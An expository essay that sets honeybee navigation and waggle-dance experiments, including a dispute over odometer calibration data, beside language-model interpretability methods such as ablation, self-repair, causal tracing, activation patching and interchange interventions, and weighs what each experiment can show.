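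Randolf Menzel, a co-author of the 2005 radar study, has become the main defender of the map account. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (Menzel, 2023), he proposes that before bees forage, they explore the area around the hive and store aerial views linked to compass directions. Following a dance would then call up the views along the indicated route. The dispute over whether bees have such a map is older. In *Reply to Cheung et al* (Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues, 2014), Menzel and several co-authors answered critics of the idea and maintained that a cognitive map was still the best interpretation of the navigation data.

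Wang and colleagues, with Menzel as senior author, tested the map account in a 2025 experiment. Their dancers flew north along a gravel road to the feeder. The team caught recruits and released some at the hive, some beside a similar north-running road, and some on even grassland 185 m from the second release site. Under a pure vector account, recruits should fly much the same way from all three places. If they expect the landscape the dancer saw, those released at the similar road should behave more like those released at the hive.

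This is largely what happened. All 21 hive-released recruits made a straight initial flight, compared with 19 of 24 released at the road and 12 of 21 released on the grass. The difference between road and grass was not statistically significant, so the initial flights only weakly support the map. The search flights differed more clearly. Recruits released at the road searched along it, to about the distance the dancers had flown, while those released on the grass mostly searched close to where they had started. The road group's search flights were also significantly straighter than the grass group's.

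Wang and colleagues use data from earlier experiments to argue against the alternative explanation that bees simply like to follow roads. Recruits from a hive 4.4 km away did not follow the roads when released in the same fields. Neither did local recruits released beside a north-south road after the dancers had flown to their feeder over grass.

These controls rule out a general habit of following roads, but a road may still help a bee hold her course when it runs the way she is already trying to fly, even if she did not expect a road. The controls do not test this possibility. The recruits from the distant hive made no initial directed flights, so they had no course to hold, and the local recruits had followed dances for a feeder to the east-northeast, so the north-south road did not lie along their route. Researchers could run a more decisive test by having dancers fly north over grass,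 then releasing their recruits at a north-running road. If the map account is right, the road should confuse the recruits because they did not expect it. If the simpler account is right, the road should still help them.

### A detour through a tunnel

Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, took the opposite approach and tried to remove the landscape from the test. They trained foragers to a feeder 12.4 m along a narrow tunnel. The walls had a random black and white pattern, and a mesh roof let the bees see the sky but no nearby landmarks. The team then caught foragers and new recruits as they left the hive and put them into a different tunnel, 2 m long and open at the far end. This tunnel forced them to set off at an angle to the correct direction. A camera recorded which way they turned when they came out.

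A bee that had lost track of her position might continue in the direction of the tunnel. One that remembered only the compass direction of the food would turn back to that direction, so a 45-degree detour would lead to a 45-degree turn. A bee that also kept track of the detour would aim at the food's location from her new position and turn about 52 degrees. Keeping a running record of one's own movements is called path integration.

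Both foragers and recruits turned toward the food's expected location as soon as they came out, and their final bearings were centered on it. They left the camera's view in 0.8 seconds on average, which gave them little time to look for landmarks. There was no food at that location to attract them, because the real feeder was in another tunnel. For the recruits, the dance is the only plausible source of the direction.

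The individual bees were much less accurate than the group. Their bearings scattered widely, and some recruits flew more than 90 degrees off. Experienced foragers scattered almost as much as recruits. But when the team tested the same forager repeatedly, her flights were often fairly consistent, so much of the scatter came from differences between bees. The dances also varied, and nearly all of the 24 dancers the team analyzed made at least one or two waggle runs more than 60 degrees off the food's direction.

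Hadjitofi and colleagues also tried to predict where individual recruits would fly from what they had felt in the hive. A recruit touches the dancer with her antennae, and the team had earlier proposed a neural circuit that could combine the position of the antennae with the bee's angle to gravity to recover the dance's direction. All six recruits with complete antenna recordings flew within the range the model predicted, and several flights matched the model better than the dancer's own angle did. Six bees are too few to establish the mechanism, but the experiment begins to test how recruits read the dance, in addition to whether they use it.

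The scatter makes the limits of the dance clearer. Von Frisch reported recruits arriving within 15 degrees of the advertised direction, which fits Gould's finding that von Frisch's layout made recruits look more accurate than they were. Other cues must help recruits narrow the search. Hadjitofi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an odor up to 60 degrees off a bee's course can redirect her. Poor flying skill is unlikely to cause the scatter. University of Freiburg researchers who tracked bees with drones found that individuals keep to personal routes to within centimeters, according to Open Magazine's *Honey Bees Follow Personal Flight Routes With Incredible Precision, Study Finds*.

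The detour experiment shows that bees can express a direction without help from landmarks, but the map account also allows for this. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether bees in flight compare the dance vector with their own path integration, which a 2025 review, *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* by Egelhaaf and Lindemann, treats as an open question. The predicted turns of 45 and 52 degrees differ by only 7 degrees, far less than the scatter between bees. Foragers tested on several detours seemed to converge on one location, which favors the larger turn, but Hadjitofi and colleagues say that they need more examples. Bigger detours would separate the predictions better, but bees often refused to fly detours of 60 degrees or more.

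### Doubts about the honeybee odometer

The tunnel method depends on earlier work on how bees measure distance. A bee judges how far she has flown by how much the scene moves across her eyes. In a narrow patterned tunnel, the close walls make the image move fast, so after flying a few meters she dances as if she had flown hundreds. In a 2000 paper in *Science*, Mandyam Srinivasan and three co-authors calibrated this "odometer" and found that each millisecond of waggling corresponded to 17.7 degrees of image motion.

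Luebbert and Pachter (2024), in *The miscalibration of the honeybee odometer*, questioned that number and the data in several related papers. The calculation starts from a line fitted to dances for outdoor feeders:

waggle duration in milliseconds = 96 + 1.88 × distance in meters

The 2000 paper equated 186 m of outdoor flight with 6,180 degrees of image motion. At 1.88 milliseconds per meter, 186 m adds 350 milliseconds to the waggle run, which gives 17.7 degrees per millisecond. Luebbert and Pachter include the constant 96 milliseconds, so their run lasts 446 milliseconds and the result is 13.9 degrees per millisecond.

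Srinivasan, Tautz and Stuart (2024), in *Response to Claims Made by Luebbert and Pachter*, reply that the constant was left out of the 2000 paper on purpose, because the aim was to calibrate the odometer during cruising flight. This is a fair defense of 17.7 as the extra image motion per extra millisecond, but not as a factor for converting the length of a whole waggle run into image motion, which is how several later works quote it. They also argue that no single calibration in milliseconds per meter can hold everywhere, since the scene moves faster for a bee flying low over a meadow than for one flying high.

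A second dispute concerns the camera, which filmed 25 frames a second. Every waggle run should therefore have been a multiple of 40 milliseconds, and so should the sum of any set of runs. Luebbert and Pachter found that none of the reported averages, multiplied by the number of runs, gave such a sum. For the feeder at 60 m, the average of 217.5 milliseconds over 92 runs implies 500.25 frames. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the misfits to rounding. Exactly 500 frames would give an average of 217.4 milliseconds, which is 0.1 milliseconds less. By their count, rounding fully explains six of the ten averages. The other four are off by at most 0.2 milliseconds, which they suggest could come from inconsistent rounding or a few dropped trials. Discrepancies of this size have almost no effect on the fitted line.

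Luebbert and Pachter also thought the data fitted a straight line too well. In their main simulation, only 0.6 percent of runs gave a fit as good as the published one. Stuart (2024), in *Miscalibration of simulations*, pointed out that this simulation drew each bee's average from the spread of individual waggle runs, although averages vary much less than the runs that go into them. For one feeder at 110 m, the 93 individual runs had a standard deviation of 66 milliseconds. If the runs were independent, their average would have a standard error of only about 7 milliseconds. The true figure is higher because runs by the same bee resemble one another, but calculating it would require the raw data, which Srinivasan and colleagues say are no longer available. Under a different assumption, Luebbert and Pachter's own simulations matched the published fit 19 percent of the time, so a fit that good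 is hardly suspicious in a single paper.

The duplicated graphs are harder to dismiss. Luebbert and Pachter found identical data reported for different experimental conditions in papers from 1996 and 1997, such as a tunnel width of 11 cm in one paper and 7 cm in the other. The *Journal of Experimental Biology* issued expressions of concern about both papers in June 2024, according to The Transmitter's *Postdoc's grad-school sleuthing raises questions about bee waggle-dance data*. Srinivasan took sole responsibility for any errors and said they did not alter the conclusions. He and his co-authors say the errors were inadvertent data entry mistakes that have since been corrected, and they deny manipulation. *Science* examined the concerns about the 2000 paper and said it stood by the paper "at this time".

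Luebbert and Pachter want other researchers to repeat the experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that other laboratories have already replicated the basic findings, which would be better support for the odometer than any reanalysis of papers whose raw data are gone. Pachter told The Transmitter that the doubts concern Srinivasan's work, not von Frisch's discovery. A wrong calibration would change the estimate of how much image motion a dance stands for, but it would not explain why Gould's recruits changed stations when he moved the lamp.

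## Removing parts of a network

Von Frisch sealed his foragers' scent glands to see whether the behavior survived without them. Interpretability researchers do the same with ablation, and they can repeat it thousands of times on the same network with the same input. Ablation works best when rival explanations involve different parts of the network. If researchers disagree about which of two sets of attention heads produces a behavior, they can remove each set in turn and see which removal disrupts the behavior. This is harder when the sets overlap or when other parts compensate for the loss. The value substituted for a removed part's output can also cause disruption itself.

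### Which heads learn from examples in the prompt?

A capable language model will continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", even though the prompt doesn't state the task. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. It suggested that in large models these heads continue patterns even when the earlier text only resembles the current text, as well as when it repeats exactly.

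Olsson and colleagues' evidence was strongest for small models. In models with attention heads but no MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They also found that in-context learning improves suddenly early in training, just as induction heads form. One-layer models show neither change, because an induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. When they altered the architecture so that induction heads could form in a single layer, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement too.

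For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents correlations and some striking examples, such as a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also helped to translate between English, French and German. The paper reports no ablations of its full-scale models, and it warns that some other change at the same point in training might produce both the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning.

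A second explanation came from two research groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel. They found that a model's activations contain a compact representation of the task, now called a function vector. To build one, researchers average the output of each of certain heads over many prompts for the same task, such as naming capitals, and add up the averages. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. The heads that supply the vector are called function-vector heads, or FV heads.

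Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations directly in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

- For the induction score, they showed the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice and measured how much attention the head paid to the token that induction would copy.
- For the FV score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how far the right answer recovered.

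They then compared the top 2 percent of heads on each score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the scores were correlated. The top FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score.

This correlation affected the first round of ablations, in which Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20 percent of a model's heads and tested it on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random heads, and the gap between FV and induction heads closed as they removed more heads. Overlap between FV and induction heads could explain both results, since a longer list of induction heads includes more FV heads.

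Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test with what they call exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they spared the top 2 percent of FV heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced it a lot. Earlier studies had probably credited induction heads with an effect that came from heads in both groups. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

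Researchers had also tested the two explanations on different behaviors. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy on tasks with examples. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the result reversed in most of the larger models, and removing induction heads did more damage. Some of the disagreement therefore came from using one name for two abilities.

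The comparison also favors FV heads somewhat. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on tasks with examples, but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, so a head can't do well just by being useful on one particular task, but a head selected for helping with such tasks in general still has an advantage. The exclusion rule is also loose, because a head just outside the top 2 percent for induction can still be a fairly strong induction head. The ablations are good evidence that large models can do these tasks without most of their induction heads, but weaker evidence that the remaining heads work as the function-vector account describes.

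Induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads each include more than one kind. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified induction heads that copy whole words or concepts and work in parallel with those that copy single tokens. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it word for word. An experimenter who checked only whether the meaning was preserved might have seen little change. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, divided candidate FV heads into "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. If an experimenter removes both kinds together, their effects partly cancel, and the group looks less important than its members are.

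### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined seven of the models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as FV heads had high induction scores early on, which then fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt considered two explanations for why induction scores fall in some FV heads during training. In the first, induction is a stepping stone, and training replaces it in these heads with a more effective mechanism. In the second, the heads end up doing both jobs, and their scores fall because their attention is divided. Yin and Steinhardt favored the first, because removing FV heads with low induction scores still did a lot of harm. But some FV heads never had high induction scores, which the stepping-stone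 account does not explain. The scores only measure what happened in each head, so they cannot establish whether the early induction stage was necessary. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to find out.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar test by reducing the incentive to copy. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch but did not score its predictions of tokens it could have copied from an earlier repeated phrase. This excluded 31.7 percent of the training tokens. To control for the smaller amount of training signal, they trained another model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, the normal model repeated random sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy and the random-exclusion model with 93.5 percent, while the model with less incentive to copy reached 13.3 percent.

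That model ended up with one strong induction head, compared with 12 in the normal model. Even so, it averaged 19.5 percent accuracy on 34 tasks that call for more than copying, against 20.6 percent for the normal model. When Şahin and colleagues made sure the right answer never appeared among the examples, it averaged 22.1 percent, against 15.1 percent for the normal model. FV heads still formed, and the model still depended on them.

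So this kind of learning does not require the sudden rise of strong induction heads. A weaker version of the stepping-stone account could still be true, because some induction-like attention remained and might have been enough to help.

### When zero is the wrong replacement

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, starts from a demonstration in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked the model Qwen3-32B a riddle whose answer was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 selected neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the original answer unchanged. To find out how much a result like this reveals about the neurons, Yavuz ran two studies on smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons.

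In the first, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons by how much setting them to zero affected the answer. Zeroing all 12 reduced the answer margin, the logit difference between the right and wrong options, by 27 percent. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The same neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and for ten new ones, where zeroing them cut the margin by 24 percent. Most readers would conclude that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

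Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. Each neuron's activation was nearly the same whatever the question. A typical activation was 2.53 in size and differed from the neuron's average by only 0.12, so it could carry very little information about which country was being asked about. Later parts of the model apparently depend on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and zeroing them removed it.

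Zeroing the neurons should cause a drop whether they supply the fact or a constant, so the 27 percent figure does not favor either explanation. The swap distinguishes the two, and it showed no question-specific content. His selection method may have made this outcome more likely, since zero is furthest from normal for neurons with large, steady activations. He also changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, so the neurons might still carry question-specific content at earlier positions.

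The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model must first identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He counted an answer as flipped if the model then ranked the intermediate name, such as Simba, above the right answer. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

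A group of 12 neurons has 2¹², or 4,096, subsets if the empty one counts, so Yavuz was able to test all of them.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flipped the answer | Size of the smallest subset that did | Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
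| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

The full group was therefore rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 flipped cases two separate parts of it were each enough to flip the answer. This could happen without the model containing two copies of a mechanism. If the neurons' effects simply added up, two separate subsets could each flip the answer whenever the group's total effect was more than twice the margin and divided evenly enough. An answer the model barely prefers would then be easy to flip in many ways, which fits Yavuz's results. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. He chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data, and he identified the separate subsets from logits without checking what the model would write.

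These neurons were more specific than those in the first study. They had a large effect on their own question and its rephrasings but little effect on other two-step questions. Still, replacing their activations with values from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin a lot, so some of the effect came from general disruption.

### Why a failed removal is hard to interpret

Zeroing made Yavuz's neurons look more informative than they were. Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because later parts of the network change their output when it is gone. Researchers call this self-repair.

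*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how later layers compensate for a removed layer in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's chosen answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter removes the layer and lets everything after it respond. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also break later steps.

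The later layers had changed in two ways. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP layers that normally lowered the answer's logit also lowered it less. For removals in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected as the cause of such compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors networks that have backups.

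Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads too, in several model families and on ordinary text. They define it as:

self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

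Some of this compensation happens without a backup. Layer normalization divides the final state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they call the figure a rough guide. Cancellation can also reduce the effect of removing a head. Suppose one head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to that head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

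Removing a part may leave the behavior unchanged for several reasons. The part may not contribute to the behavior, another part may take over when it is removed, or other parts may already cancel most of its contribution. Measuring the part's direct effect on the output can rule out the first reason for parts that act on the output directly. This doesn't help with an attention head that only passes information to later parts, because it may have no direct effect to measure.

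Yin and Steinhardt found that large models hardly need their induction heads, though self-repair could be hiding a contribution from these heads. Rushing and Nanda mention that induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, which counts against this possibility, but they describe the observation as anecdotal.

### Is the compensation there before the removal?

An ordinary ablation can give the same result for a backup that switches on after damage and for a component that was always working against the effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, distinguished the two by removing a signal gradually. Their models judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two "core" neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They paired each true statement with a false one and set the core neurons to values between those the two statements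 produce. They call the setting a dose, λ, which is 1 when the core has its normal value, 0 at the halfway point and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement.

A backup that switches on should stay flat until enough of the signal has gone, and then rise. A counterweight should change steadily from the start:

contribution of a later part = its baseline + γ × λ

A negative γ means that the part opposes the core's signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 percent of the part's range.

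They conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present. The evidence for this task is good, although another smooth curve might fit the five doses nearly as well. Extending the conclusion to self-repair in general is premature, because they tested one kind of question and chose parts whose outputs relate to words for truth or falsity. In a different task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. It finds that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, without any ablation.

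The dose scale also helps to explain Yavuz's first study. For an activation halfway between two prompts' values, setting it to zero amounts to this dose:

λ = 2 × halfway value ÷ difference between the two values

One neuron has a halfway value of 2.53, and two questions put it 0.12 above and below that. Zeroing the neuron moves it 2.53 from the halfway value, which is a dose of about 21 on a scale where normal values lie between −1 and 1. An intervention this far outside the normal range unsurprisingly affected the answer.

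### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers often check a claim about where a model stores something by changing the model there. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way of locating facts that uses activation patching to test for sufficiency. Hase, Bansal and colleagues describe and test the method in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The experimenter then patches activations from the noise-free run into a few neighboring layers at a time. The layers that most restore the probability of "Seattle" are said to store the fact.

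On average, the strongest effects came from MLP layers in the early to middle part of the network. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer to make the model give a new answer. It worked very well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

Hase and colleagues checked this one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalls correctly. For many of them, causal tracing pointed to layers well outside the range researchers usually edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts traced to that layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation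 in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Success varied more in those tests, but tracing still explained at most an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation. It explained the most when the editing task used the same noisy input as the tracing.

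Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with helping to show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better when it targets that token. In their view, tracing finds where information passes through during a run, while editing finds where a change can override the answer. Many layers could hold a given fact, and an edit to one can outweigh what several others contribute. They admit that this is puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it should matter where information enters.

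Yavuz's later results make overriding more plausible, at least for single neurons, because separate groups of neurons could often push a model to the same wrong answer. A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but in GPT-J, layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact could also control the answer.

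## Swapping and overwriting a network's internal states

A successful override reveals little about how a model normally reaches the right answer. Gould's lamp experiment was more informative because the rival explanations predicted different destinations for the recruits. Activation patching can do the same in a network if the experimenter chooses two inputs for which each explanation predicts a different answer after the swap.

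### Swaps that an algorithm predicts

Suppose a network adds three numbers. One proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third, while a rival adds the last two and then the first. Both always give the correct sum, so the network's answers can't show which one it uses, if either. The algorithms differ only in the intermediate sum they compute.

To find out which sum the network computes, researchers run it on a base input, such as 1, 2, 3, and on a source input, such as 4, 5, 7. ("Base" and "source" are the terms in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied this kind of test to the language model Alpaca.) They choose activations that might hold the intermediate sum and copy them from the source run into the base run. The network's answer then depends on what those activations hold:

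- 12 if they hold the sum of the first two numbers, since 4 + 5 + 3 = 12
- 13 if they hold the sum of the last two, since 1 + 5 + 7 = 13
- 16 if they hold the final answer for the source input
- 6 if they hold nothing that the rest of the network uses

If the source input were 4, 5, 6, both algorithms would predict 12, so the swap would not help distinguish between them.

This test is an interchange intervention. The researchers make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, then check whether the outputs match. Over many pairs of inputs, they calculate:

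interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output ÷ all swaps tested

Accuracy is the percentage of pairs for which the outputs match. It depends on the choice of pairs. If the algorithm predicts an unchanged answer for half of them, swapping activations that have no effect on the output would still score about 50 percent.

The theory behind the method is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The theory treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models of the same process, one detailed and one simple. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm, such as "sum of the first two numbers", to a set of activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing those activations has the same result as changing the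 matching variable. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100 percent means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means it does so approximately. In practice, the score covers only the swaps researchers have tried, so a perfect result on 1,000 pairs doesn't rule out a mismatch on another.

A network may spread one variable over many neurons that also carry other information, so copying whole neurons would copy that information too. To address this, distributed interchange interventions apply a reversible transformation to the activations, like rotating the axes of a graph, swap only some of the new coordinates, and then transform back. Researchers usually have to search for a transformation that works, which gives them more chances to find a match by accident.

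*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) distinguishes work on interchange interventions from causal mediation analysis, which includes ordinary activation patching and the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts. Those methods can measure how much a part of the network affects the output without a proposed algorithm. An interchange intervention requires a proposed algorithm that specifies the output for every pair of inputs, so its failures can be more informative.

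*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a variant that tests what a hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If the activations hold only the sum of the first two numbers, then replacing their values from the input 1, 2, 3 with their values from 3, 0, 8 should leave the answer at 6, because 3 + 0 equals 1 + 2. If they hold the sum of the last two numbers, the answer should change to 9. The experimenter makes every replacement that the hypothesis allows, throughout the network, and measures how much of the normal behavior remains. Redwood Research used this method to refine accounts of induction in a small language model and of a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

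Causal scrubbing can reveal that a hypothesis leaves out something important, but vague hypotheses pass easily. The hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows no replacements, so the behavior doesn't change and the hypothesis passes without explaining anything.

### Which object belongs to which person?

Language models often have to keep track of which things in a text go together, a task that researchers call binding. Take the sentence "Mia has the key, Leo has the map, Zoe has the coin", followed by the question "What does Mia have?" A capable model answers "key". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compare three ways in which it could do so:

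- In the positional mechanism, the model works out that Mia is in the first pair and retrieves the object from the first pair.
- In the lexical mechanism, it keeps the name "Mia" and retrieves the object bound to that name.
- In the reflexive mechanism, it obtains a pointer to the word "key" itself and follows the pointer.

The architecture can make the third mechanism necessary, even though it seems roundabout. Attention in these models only looks back at earlier text, so the position of "Mia", which comes before "key", can't store anything about the key. The model therefore can't answer "Who has the key?" by finding a label for the key at "Mia". But the position of "key" can store a pointer back to "Mia", which the model can retrieve when it processes the question and follow in a later layer.

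The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms all give the same answer on an ordinary prompt. To separate them, the experimenter runs the model on a second prompt: "Leo has the key, Mia has the coin, Zoe has the map. What does Mia have?" The experimenter then copies the activation at the last token from this run into the run on the original prompt. A positional signal refers to the second pair, which contains the map in the original. A lexical signal refers to Mia, who has the key in the original. A reflexive signal points to the word "coin".

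With only three pairs, a swap that had no effect would look like evidence for one of the mechanisms, because the normal answer is the key, the map or the coin whichever person the original question asks about. Adding "Sam has the rope" to the end of both sentences and asking about Sam in the original solves this, because the normal answer becomes the rope.

| What the copied activation contains | Answer after the swap |
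|---|---|
| "Second pair" | Map |
| "Mia" | Key |
| A pointer to "coin" | Coin |
| Nothing relevant | Rope |

The answer "coin" is still ambiguous because it is also the correct answer to the source question, so the copied activation might contain the answer itself and no pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by replacing the source answer with a word missing from the original text, as if Mia had a ring in the source sentence. If the activation contained the answer, the model would output "ring", whereas a pointer would have nothing in the original text to point to. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, swapping the activation at the last layer before retrieval did not produce the missing word. Swapping it one layer later did, so the model can output words absent from the text. Both results are consistent with the model following a pointer between those two layers.

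### Three mechanisms at once

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, including matching objects to boxes, and two of them did ten. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups, each a pair like "Mia" and "key" or a set of three related words.

Position controlled the answer when the copied signal indicated the first or last group. In Gemma 2 2B, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers when the signal indicated a group in the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the question asked for the first word in a group, as expected from the backward-looking attention, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when it asked for the last word. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but came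 from groups close to the indicated position, so the model seems to represent position only roughly in the middle of a long list.

Earlier researchers had concluded that models retrieve bound words by position, and the strongest evidence came from lists of two or three groups. Such lists have at most one group that is not at an end, so the conclusion was reasonable for them. Longer lists also make the text longer, which could have caused the change by itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to the shorter lists until all the texts were equally long, and the number of groups still accounted for most of the change.

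Blocking attention gave separate evidence that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms use different routes. To answer a question like "What is in Box Q?", the model has to retrieve a pointer from the earlier mention of Box Q. When the researchers blocked attention from the box name in the question to that mention and the token after it, accuracy fell to 6 percent. For "Which box is the medicine in?", the word "medicine" is itself the label to search for, and accuracy was still 90 percent when they blocked its attention to all the listed objects and boxes.

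A method from Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, allowed the team to put the three mechanisms into one causal model. It gives each group in the list a score:

score of a group = positional term + lexical term + reflexive term

The positional term is highest for the indicated group and falls off on either side, more gradually in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group. In a list of 20, the three signals have 8,000 possible combinations. The researchers made 150 swaps for each combination and averaged the model's probabilities. They fitted the terms to 70 percent of the results and kept the rest for validation and testing.

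They then compared the predicted probabilities with the real ones. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon similarity, is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. It differs from interchange intervention accuracy, which checks only whether the outputs match. The results for Gemma 2 2B, on a task about musicians, styles and instruments, were:

| Causal model | Asked for first word | Asked for middle word | Asked for last word |
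|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, spread over nearby groups | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasize the contrast between their combined model, which averages 0.95, and the exact positional account, which averages 0.44. This contrast makes the positional view look worse than it is. The exact version puts all its probability on one group, so it does badly whenever the network is uncertain, and it scores even lower than assigning every group equal probability. The positional view could reasonably treat position as a noisy signal instead, and that version averages about 0.76,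 still clearly below the combined model. However, the target was an average over 150 swaps, so 0.95 describes how well the combined model predicts typical behavior, and its predictions for single prompts may be less accurate.

Simply adding the signals' effects also misses how they interact. When the lexical and positional signals indicated nearby groups, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. When the lexical and reflexive signals were close together, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one.

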